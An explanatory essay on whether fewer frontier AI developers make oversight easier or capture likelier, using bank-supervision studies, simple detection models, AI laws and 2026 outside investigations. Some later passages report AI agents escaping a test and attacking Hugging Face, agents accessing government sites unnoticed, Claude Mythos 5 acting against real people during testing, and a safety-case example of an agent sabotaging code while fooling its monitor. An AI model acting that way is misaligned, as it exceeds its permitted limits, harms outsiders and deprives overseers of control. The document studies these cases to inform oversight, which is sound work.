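# Whether fewer frontier AI developers are easier to oversee or easier to capture

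## The two arguments and the terms they use

Frontier AI developers are companies or projects that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful exist, and as of December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Leaders of all five and the head of the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The nearest foreign rivals are Chinese companies such as Alibaba, whose Qwen models were already close behind the American leaders in 2024, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Few people dispute that outsiders should check what these companies do. People disagree about whether having so few companies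 makes them easier to check or makes it easier for them to influence the people who check them.

One argument for having fewer developers is that it would reduce racing. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, favours mergers or cooperation between competing AI companies because a cautious company with a clear lead can take its time, while close rivals may cut corners to stay in front. The essay opposes mergers up and down the supply chain because a company that owns its chips, data and models doesn't depend on anyone who could slow it down.

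*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, formalizes the racing argument. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task a person can. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of the pool into speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Consolidation improves welfare in some versions of the model, but so can rules on resources, binding commitments and cautious public entry into the race. The model therefore supports changing incentives, but it supports mergers only in some cases.

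The argument about outside checks is more practical. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He took the idea from bank supervisors who work inside the banks they watch. Placing a standing team inside every developer is feasible if there are five of them, but probably not if there are five hundred. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted a frontier AI statute to cover large developers as whole companies, as American law does in finance and insurance. That proposal doesn't require reducing the number of developers, but it is easier to run while there are few.

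Opponents of having fewer developers begin with concerns about power. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026), an essay for the Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that a smaller market is more susceptible to capture because officials and corporate leaders come to protect each other's interests. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) adds that a company that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the frontier's governor. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier warning from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that a Biden administration order on the most powerful computers would create "an OPEC of AI".

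Amodei's plan drew the same objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Amodei leads one of the incumbents and Andreessen's firm funds younger companies that would like to challenge them. This is a reason to judge the arguments by the mechanisms they describe rather than by who makes them.

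The two camps also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Frazier concedes that having many labs at the frontier may make loss of control or the theft of a model more likely. Korinek and Vipra, who worry about concentration, accept that efforts to make the market more competitive may conflict with safety regulation. Frazier's answer is that concentration brings certain harm and competition only potential harm, but his evidence doesn't show that the harm is certain. It consists mainly of the American telegraph monopoly and the drug industry, where, by his own account, heavy approval rules keep small companies out. In the drug industry, then, the rules produce the concentration, and the claim that concentration distorts the rules needs separate evidence.

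### Overseers, capture and indispensability

A frontier developer is a company that trains the strongest AI models, unlike the thousands of companies that only build products on existing models.

An overseer is any outside body that checks developers, whether it can punish them or only report on them. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules and enforce them. An auditor examines a developer's systems or controls and reports on them, but has no power to punish. A verifier checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. One organisation can do two of these jobs. For example, Amodei's evaluators would audit a company's training process and also verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

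Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. It doesn't require bribery. A town taxi board, for example, might stop issuing licences to newcomers after years of friendly contact with taxi owners. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and approved no new trunk carrier (a large airline on the main routes) in 40 years. The case suggests a loop in which a few incumbents shape rules that keep out competitors. It doesn't show how much worse the problem becomes when six companies turn into three, which anyone deciding on a merger would need to know.

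Political capture of companies is the reverse case, in which people who hold government power use companies for their own ends. For example, a mayor might make the town's only bus company carry his supporters to rallies for free. People often group both kinds of capture under "concentration of power", but the remedies can conflict. A strong agency with wide discretion is better able to resist pressure from a company, but it also gives a politician more power to coerce that company.

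A company is indispensable when suspending it would do more harm to the overseer or the public than they will accept. For example, a village council does not suspend the only doctor for miles over sloppy paperwork, even if the council is honest. Indispensability differs from capture because an honest overseer still wants to act but can't accept the harm that would follow, while a captured overseer doesn't want to act.

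### What "fewer" can mean

The plain meaning is a lower count. Two of six companies merge, or one gives up, and five remain.

A market can also become more concentrated while the number of companies stays the same, if one company pulls far ahead. Economists measure this with the effective number of firms, which is one divided by the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Six companies with equal shares give an effective number of six. If one company has 75 per cent and the other five have 5 per cent each, the effective number is 1 / (0.75² + 5 × 0.05²), or about 1.7.

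AI has already moved between these states. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model in September 2023. By November 2024, sixteen labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the top-ranked model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one when users compared their answers. Korinek and Vipra also describe how a wide lead could return. A lab with better models for its own internal use makes faster progress on the next model, so its lead keeps growing if further progress does not get harder too quickly. They call this an intelligence feedback loop. In 2024 it was mostly a forecast. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had been the main driver of faster progress across the industry since roughly the summer. That doesn't tell us whether the leader gains more from the loop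 than its rivals do. If it does, the effective number could fall towards one without any mergers.

How concentrated the industry looks also depends on what is measured. In late 2024 the leading models were close in capability, but OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue. Shares of capability are the better measure for someone worried about a catastrophic failure, and shares of customers are better for someone worried about a developer becoming indispensable.

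It is harder to say whether companies that coordinate count as one developer or several. Five developers that agree on a common limit to the pace of training act as a single developer on pace, but they are still five organisations to inspect, with five sets of employees who might report wrongdoing.

Going from two developers to a single project, in which one organisation does all the frontier development in a country or an alliance, differs in kind from going from six to five. When six become five, each remaining developer still has four rivals that understand the technology and would profit from exposing a scandal, and an overseer that suspends one developer can still point the public to four others. These advantages weaken somewhat but remain. When two become one, no rival is left with the expertise to contradict the developer's account of its own systems, and a suspension means that nobody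 supplies the most advanced systems. The government and the project have only each other to deal with. Designers of a single project could write substitutes for the lost advantages into its charter, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that these would be easier to reverse because they would rest on policy rather than competitive survival.

The gain jumps at the same step, from two developers to one, because that ends the race between companies at home, though a race with a foreign project may continue or speed up. So evidence about mergers in markets of six or eight firms, in AI or elsewhere, is a poor guide to what a single project would do.

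### Seeing, deciding and imposing a cost

For oversight to change anything, someone outside the company has to see the problem, an overseer then has to decide to act, and the action has to result in something the developer would rather avoid, such as a fine, a delay or a suspension.

The stages of oversight should be considered separately because a gain at one can be outweighed by losses at the others. Let *s* be the chance that an overseer sees a given problem, *d* the chance that it decides to act once it has seen the problem, and *c* the chance that it can impose a meaningful penalty once it has decided to act. The chance that the problem has any consequence for the developer is *s* × *d* × *c*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that with six developers the values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives 0.36. With two developers, the overseer can look much more closely, so *s* rises to 0.9.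 But the companies have more political weight, so *d* falls to 0.6, and each company is harder to do without, so *c* falls to 0.5. The chance of any consequence falls to 0.27, even though the overseer is nearly twice as likely to see the problem.

The conclusion reverses if an overseer of six developers would catch only a fifth of the problems. The product for six is then about 0.14, and two developers are the better arrangement. Two people can therefore agree on every effect of concentration and still disagree about whether to welcome it, because they have different views on which stage is weakest today.

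The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It treats the stages as separate, but a company that expects no penalty has less reason either to hide its problems or to fix them. It also measures only whether a developer is penalized, not whether it deserved to be. Political capture of companies can coexist with vigorous enforcement, since the mayor's inspectors may be busy penalizing businesses that didn't support him.

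Existing overseers cover the stages unevenly. At the seeing stage, evaluators include METR, the independent organisation that Amodei gave as his example of who might work inside the companies. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models, and California's SB 53 law makes developers disclose certain safety information. Seeing is still patchy. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator in mid-2026. The company itself had missed the intrusion, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

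The later stages are less developed, at least in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe a federal government that falls back on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Görgen notes that the White House Accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine their makers, but its leverage is limited. Korinek and Vipra observed that the EU has no leading lab of its own and risks driving foreign companies away if its rules become too burdensome, and that Google and Anthropic had both released early models late in Europe. No verifier between states is checking frontier training, because governments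 have not yet agreed on a limit to check.

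## How a small number of companies lets overseers look more closely

An overseer with a fixed staff can spend more time on each company when there are fewer companies. This should raise *s*, the chance that the overseer sees a given problem. How much it rises depends on how long the staff need to learn how a company works before they can check it, and on whether a merged company takes longer to understand than the companies that formed it.

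Most of the evidence comes from banking. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, records how many hours its supervisors spend on individual banks, and economists have compared those hours with what later happened to the banks.

### A model of staff hours

Suppose an overseer has *H* staff-hours a year and divides them equally among *N* companies. At each company the staff need *F* hours of study before their checks can find anything. They have to learn how the company trains its models, where it keeps its records and which employees can answer which questions. An accountant with a new client spends the first weeks in much the same way. The time left for checking each company is

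*H*/*N* − *F*

Suppose overseers have 60,000 staff hours a year (*H*), about what 30 people work, and need 5,000 hours (*F*) to learn how each company operates. With three companies, each gets 20,000 hours, which leaves 15,000 for checking. With six, each gets 10,000, which leaves 5,000. With twelve, each gets 5,000, and learning takes all of it.

One simple formula for converting hours of checking into a chance of finding a problem is 1 − e^(−*h*/10,000), where *h* is the number of hours. The chance rises quickly at first, because the staff find the easy problems early, and then flattens out.

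| Companies | Hours for each | Hours left for checking | Chance of detecting a given problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 7,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 78% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 92% |
| 1 | 60,000 | 55,000 | over 99% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real overseer. Going from six companies to three doubles the hours available for each company but triples the hours left for checking each one, because the overseer no longer has to study the other three. Once *N* reaches *H*/*F*, here twelve, studying the companies takes all the overseer's time and leaves none for checking them.

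Most of the gain in detection comes well before the industry shrinks to one company. Going from twelve companies to three adds 78 percentage points, while going from two to one adds about 8. Saving overseers' staff time is a weak reason for a single national project, because that last step adds little and removes the only remaining rival.

The overseer could also double its staff, which in this model has the same effect as halving the number of companies. With 120,000 hours, it could give each of six companies the 15,000 hours of checking that each of three would get from the original staff. Hiring thirty more people would cost far less than a round of mergers and be easier to reverse, but the overseer would have to find enough qualified people willing to work for what it can pay.

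The gain from fewer companies also depends on the overseer keeping its budget. If the number of companies falls from six to three, a legislature might decide that the overseer needs only half the staff. The overseer would then have 30,000 hours for three companies, or 10,000 each, and the chance of detection would return to 39 per cent.

The model assumes that *F* is the same every year, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose staff need 5,000 hours to learn a company in the first year but only 1,000 a year to keep up with it. From the second year, the chance of detection is 59 per cent with six companies and 85 per cent with three, so the gap narrows from 39 percentage points to 26. Even with twelve companies, the overseer now catches a third of the problems. *F* would fall less for companies that change quickly, and would stay close to its first-year level for a developer that replaced its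 training methods every year.

### When a merged company takes longer to understand

In the model so far, a company formed by merging two others is no harder to study or search than either of them was. This assumption favors mergers, because a larger company would probably take longer to examine, just as a larger warehouse takes longer to search.

If studying the merged company still takes 5,000 hours but there is twice as much to search, 15,000 hours of checking are only as effective as 7,500 would have been at one of the original companies. The chance of detection rises from 39 per cent to 53 per cent, rather than 78 per cent. All of this improvement comes from the study hours that the overseer no longer needs.

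A more general version lets the hours needed for an adequate check grow as a company's size to the power *b*. Doubling a company's size then multiplies the hours by 2^*b*. If an industry of fixed total size *S* consists of *N* equal companies, each has size *S*/*N* and needs *k*(*S*/*N*)^*b* hours, where *k* is a constant. The whole industry needs

*N* × *k*(*S*/*N*)^*b* = *kS*^*b* × *N*^(1−*b*)

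Since *k* and *S* don't change, the total varies as *N*^(1−*b*). With fewer companies, overseers therefore need fewer hours in total if *b* is below 1 and more if *b* is above 1. Going from six companies to three cuts the hours needed by 24 per cent if *b* is 0.6, leaves them the same if *b* is 1, and raises them by 23 per cent if *b* is 1.3.

One merger changes less than these figures suggest. If two of six equal companies combine and *b* is 0.6, the new company needs about 1.5 times as many hours as either did before, and the total hours needed fall by 8 per cent. If *b* is 1.3, the total rises by 8 per cent.

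Either result is plausible. Two developers that merge may need only one security system, one set of safety procedures and one team to explain them, which would keep *b* low. But a larger company has more parts that affect each other. If a merged developer uses one family of models to train another, an inspector has to understand both families and what passes between them. Economists disagree about the same question in banking, where some expect a few large banks to be easier to monitor and others think large banks are too complex for that.

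The industry's total size may not stay fixed either. If two merged developers shut down one of their two training programmes, the overseer has less to inspect, whatever the value of *b*, but it may have more to inspect if they pool their chips to train a larger system than either could have built alone. To predict the effect of a particular merger, a regulator would need to know which of these the companies planned to do.

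### Evidence from bank supervisors' hours

The effects of supervision are hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. Someone who simply compared banks would see that troubled ones get many hours of supervision, and might conclude that supervision is useless or even harmful.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got round this by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, each with its own staff, whose boundaries still reflect the geography of banking in 1913. A bank that ranks near the top of one district might rank much lower in another. At the end of 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. Supervisors in each district give extra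 time to their own largest banks, so the economists could compare those banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. They matched the banks on size, share of local deposits, complexity and types of lending.

In an earlier version of the study, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used time records from 2006 to 2014 and found that the top banks in a district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity, performance and risk ratings would predict. The top banks were the five largest in each district and any others close in size to the fifth.

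These banks were safer. Their ratio of non-performing loans (those not being repaid on schedule) was 15 to 25 per cent lower than at the matched banks. A 20 per cent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with earnings that were 9 to 10 per cent less volatile. Hirtle and colleagues equate this with the protection a bank would get from an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The difference in risk was greater in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, so close supervision doesn't have to hold a company back.

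Hirtle and colleagues also considered capture, the possibility that a bank might influence its supervisors, win lenient treatment and end up with more risk. For the banks in their sample, the benefit of close attention outweighed any such effect. But the comparison excluded the very largest banks because no bank of similar size ranked lower in another district. Those banks have the most political influence and are the closest counterparts to frontier AI developers.

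The economists could count the hours of supervision but not observe its quality. Another possible explanation is that leading banks had more valuable businesses to protect, and so more reason to be careful.

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) asked how a limited staff should divide its time, which is closer to the question in the hours model. The working paper behind the article, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), used Federal Reserve time records from 1998 to 2014 for about 770 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The average company received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, less than one full-time supervisor works.

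To separate the effect of supervision from the effect of a bank's own troubles, the researchers looked for changes in supervisory hours that were unrelated to the bank's condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more work, even if its own condition is the same. They also used the extra hours that top-ranked banks receive and the fixed calendar of examinations for smaller ones. They estimate that doubling the hours at a bank reduces its chance of failing or receiving one of the two worst ratings in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. The reduction is about 8 points for banks already in poor condition and close to zero for the best-rated banks.

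Extra hours are therefore worth much more at some companies than at others, so a good overseer would not split them equally, as the hours model does for simplicity. Eisenbach and colleagues found that bank supervisors spent more than three times as many hours on the riskiest banks as on the safest, but still fewer than they would have under a rule that treated a failure at every bank as equally serious.

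They also estimated *b* at 0.52 when they measured supervision by its effect on severe stress, 0.60 for outright failure and 0.76 for very low profits, although the last estimate is too uncertain to rule out 1. With these values in the formula for a fixed industry, going from six companies to three would save 28, 24 or 15 per cent of the hours, respectively. One large bank takes less work to supervise than two banks with the same combined size. Eisenbach and colleagues concluded that breaking up large banks would significantly increase risk unless supervisors got many more staff.

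This supports the case for fewer companies, but *b* could easily be higher in AI. Part of the saving at large banks may come from their diversification rather than from efficient supervision. A bank with loans in many places and industries can survive a slump in one of them, so it may need less supervision. A larger AI developer doesn't become safer in the same way. If two developers merge and train one model instead of two, a flaw in that model affects everything the company sells.

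Despite this saving, the hours supervisors spent on a bank rose almost in proportion to its size, because they cared disproportionately about failures at the largest banks. An overseer of three very large AI developers would probably also use any hours saved to examine each developer more closely.

#### Watching fewer companies is different from having fewer

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted attention towards banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Adjusted for size and risk, supervisory hours rose by about 90 per cent at those banks and fell by more than 20 per cent at smaller ones. Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so average risk across banks went up. Eisenbach and colleagues don't call this a mistake, because the average leaves out the damage a large bank's failure can do to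 the rest of the financial system.

The same trade-off appears in the hours model. Suppose an overseer of six AI developers puts all its staff into the three largest. Its chance of detecting a problem is 78 per cent at those three and zero at the others. The average is 39 per cent, the same as if it had divided its time equally. The three neglected developers are still training models, and they now know that nobody is checking. Focusing on the largest three makes sense if they pose most of the danger, but much less sense if the sixth developer is only a few months behind the first.

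The banking research also supports the alternative of hiring more staff. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10 per cent lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with its 2014 level of staffing. They also roughly calculate that a 1 per cent increase in the budgets of the three main federal bank supervisors would cost about $47 million and reduce the expected costs of bankruptcy by roughly $270 million. The calculation leaves out a good deal, but the estimated savings are more than five times the cost.

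#### A direct test of concentration

The two studies of supervisors' hours show that more hours make a bank safer and that large banks need fewer hours for their size. Neither measured what happens when the number of banks changes, so using them to predict the effect of a merger requires assuming that the overseer's staff, skill and willingness to act would stay the same. The studies also cover only the Federal Reserve's own staff, and state supervisors tend to rate banks differently.

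Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine came closer to testing the claim itself in *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2007). They compared 69 countries that had 47 national banking crises between 1980 and 1997, and measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of bank assets. Countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises, and this result held when they varied the analysis in many ways.

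They then tested whether concentration helps because a few banks are easier to monitor. If so, the link between concentration and crises should weaken or disappear after accounting separately for the number of banks and for the limits on their activities. The link remained, but it disappeared when they accounted for the size of the economy and weakened when they accounted for the average size of banks. Both results fit the idea that larger banks survive because they spread their lending more widely.

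The most direct evidence favours concentration but doesn't support easier monitoring as the reason. Beck and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, because the number of banks is only a crude measure of how hard monitoring is. They also compared whole national banking systems, not the effect of six companies becoming three. Still, the stability of concentrated banking systems is not enough on its own to support having fewer AI developers, because the most likely cause of that stability has no clear equivalent in AI.

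### Silicon Valley Bank

More attention helps only if it leads to action. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. In its 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had missed some of the bank's weaknesses and had identified others without making the bank fix them quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of weaknesses it had to correct), about three times the number at comparable banks.

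In November 2021, sixteen months before the run, supervisors issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet sudden demands for cash and considered lowering its rating for governance. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, staff in Washington granted a waiver that postponed the rating so that the team could gather more support for a downgrade. In May 2022 supervisors sent three urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit, and in August they lowered the ratings. An informal enforcement agreement took more than seven months to prepare and was still a draft when the bank failed.

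The study cost *F* can return when an overseer reorganizes its staff. Supervisors' scheduled hours at the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. In 2021 it passed $100 billion in assets and moved to the group of supervisors responsible for large banks, and the planned team grew from about 8 people to 20. The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank for more than 20 years, but much of the knowledge belonged to the old team, so the new team had to learn the bank first. The Federal Reserve lists the time this took among the causes of delay. *F* would probably return after a merger too, since the combined company would be new to everyone.

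Critics dispute how much the supervisors saw. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one critic argued that they had been assertive enough but had concentrated on processes instead of the risks that caused the bank to fail. The list of open findings gives this some support, since only seven of the 31 concerned the supply of cash or exposure to interest rates, while many of the rest dealt with computer systems and data security. The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog likewise found that examiners should have looked more closely at the danger from rising interest rates (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The hours model does not account for this kind of error. An overseer could spend 15,000 hours reading an AI developer's safety policies and never test whether its models behave differently when they are being watched.

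One failure is limited evidence about any system of supervision. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Eisenbach and his co-authors warned that a careful bank with competent supervisors can still fail through bad luck. The Silicon Valley Bank review draws on internal records and interviews as well as the outcome, so the delays are well established, though their causes are less certain. The Federal Reserve says it is difficult to divide the blame among the bank's managers, the rules, the supervisors and the economy from a single event.

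The review's explanations have little to do with a lack of information. Supervisors in San Francisco usually sought consensus with staff in Washington before changing a rating. The previous supervisory team had rated the bank satisfactory in mid-2021, and the new team hesitated to reverse that so soon. Staff also described pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors dropped one planned agreement about the bank's information technology because they expected policymakers not to pursue it. The review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors.

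In terms of the three-stage formula, *d*, the chance that an overseer acts on what it has seen, was low. If *d* is 0.1 and a penalty is certain once the overseer decides to impose one, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the chance of any consequence only from 5 to 9 per cent. Staffing did play some part at Silicon Valley Bank, since the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. With fewer banks to watch, supervisors might have reached this one sooner, but the enforcement agreement would still have had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two groups of staff in Washington and California's bank regulator.

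## AI rules, audits and checks designed for a handful of developers

AI oversight is too new to have time records like the Federal Reserve's, so nobody can yet measure what an extra hour of oversight achieves at an AI developer. There are some laws, several proposals and a few outside investigations. Most of these would be hard to carry out if there were hundreds of frontier developers.

### Supervising the company instead of the model

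The Carnegie Endowment's proposal to supervise developers as whole companies is the one that most openly depends on there being few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They call this entity-based regulation because the rules apply to the company, regardless of which models it builds or who uses them.

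Earlier bills usually used a property of the model to decide what they covered. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems by working on them for longer before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

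Training compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, the company could count the repeated work once or twice. It could also include or leave out the computing power that another model used to write the training data. A company could choose whichever methods kept its total below the threshold, and the regulator would then spend its time checking calculations. A law that covered only models known to be dangerous would be worse, because developers would have a reason not to look for danger.

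Some risks come from how a developer runs its company rather than from its models. A foreign government might steal a training method, or a company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers in this respect. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

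They don't say how strict supervision should be, but they describe a range. At the light end, a company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, including those still in training. A stricter regime might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest example is nuclear power, with site licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

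The number of companies matters much more when oversight is strict. A small office could read reports from fifty developers, but it could not inspect them all continuously. In the hours model, even an increase from five companies to ten would cut the overseer's chance of detecting a given problem from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Evasion should also be easier to spot when there are few developers. A developer might divide its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion, but bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in such a small industry. A fixed spending threshold will still go out of date. As budgets grow, it will cover companies well behind the frontier, and if training becomes much cheaper, it could miss a company at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that lawmakers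 will need to revise it much less often than a compute threshold.

### Which companies the laws cover

The main laws on frontier AI in the United States and Europe still use training compute as the first test of which rules apply, although the American ones add a test of company size.

| Law | Coverage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. | In force since January 2026 |
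| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's, with the same compute and revenue figures | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, plus any others the European Commission designates | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |

None of these laws names the companies it covers, and developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count is an estimate. The heaviest duties in California and New York probably fall on roughly the five to ten firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. The European law sets a threshold ten times lower, has no revenue test and applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so it covers more developers, including Chinese ones. It will cover more each year as computing power gets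 cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a threshold this broad can draw a regulator's scarce experts away from the systems that most need attention.

The American laws mainly require companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this is no longer enough. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such testing would take far more expert time for each developer than the transparency laws do.

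### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and a reviewer looks for weak steps in the argument. British nuclear operators and offshore oil companies have written safety cases for decades.

Suppose a developer argues that its internal coding agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging the company's software unnoticed in the coming year. Its tests suggest at most a 1 in 100 chance that the agent will try, and its monitoring software misses 5 per cent of attempts. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. But a reviewer might ask whether an agent that could hide its intentions during the tests would also be better at fooling the monitor. If the monitor missed half of that agent's attempts, the chance would be 1 in 200, five times the limit. A checklist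 might not catch the mistake, because both figures could be measured correctly and it would still be wrong to multiply them.

Reviewers have to read arguments like this one by one, because each depends on the details of a particular system. That is practical when five companies submit a few each year, but not when five hundred do. The workload also depends on how often the companies change their systems. If five developers each make four major releases a year, reviewers have twenty arguments to study. If two of those developers merged and the total number of releases stayed the same, reviewers would save only the time it takes to get to know one more company.

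METR, an independent evaluator, has similarly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a review published in March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the company's argument about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. In a harsher review in May, METR (2026) concluded that the AI research and development section of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought that the survey's small sample and coarse questions revealed little about the overall level of risk. METR could publish that judgement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

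### Two outside investigations in 2026

Two investigations in the second half of 2026 give a better idea of how closely outsiders can examine one developer's systems. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident that happened during its own tests, so it didn't need an invitation. In July, while AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

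#### METR at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's opening statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. The team talked to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning, which is the text a model generates as it works. METR took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of using AI models to help read the transcripts, about $400,000 at list prices.

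METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text noted it. The agents' reasoning helped show that their attack was mainly an attempt to learn how a test was scored. Press accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the test's answers, which the agents could already produce.

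This access was deep but narrow. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July and to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding whether to punish OpenAI would need to know all of this. The team also couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

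Three people working eight-hour days for six days would spend 144 hours on site. The average bank holding company in the Federal Reserve's records received about ten times as many hours of supervision every year. The comparison is imperfect because the investigators had AI tools that could read faster than any bank examiner. But much of that software was OpenAI's own, and some of it ran on a model that had taken part in the attack.

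Other investigations may last longer. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to examine four separate incidents involving its models, initially for eight weeks.

#### AISI and Claude Mythos 5

AISI published a first report on its incident on 4 August and a full investigation on 23 October. Six AISI researchers wrote the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few people at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive information. The researchers had the models' full reasoning and could run the models with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

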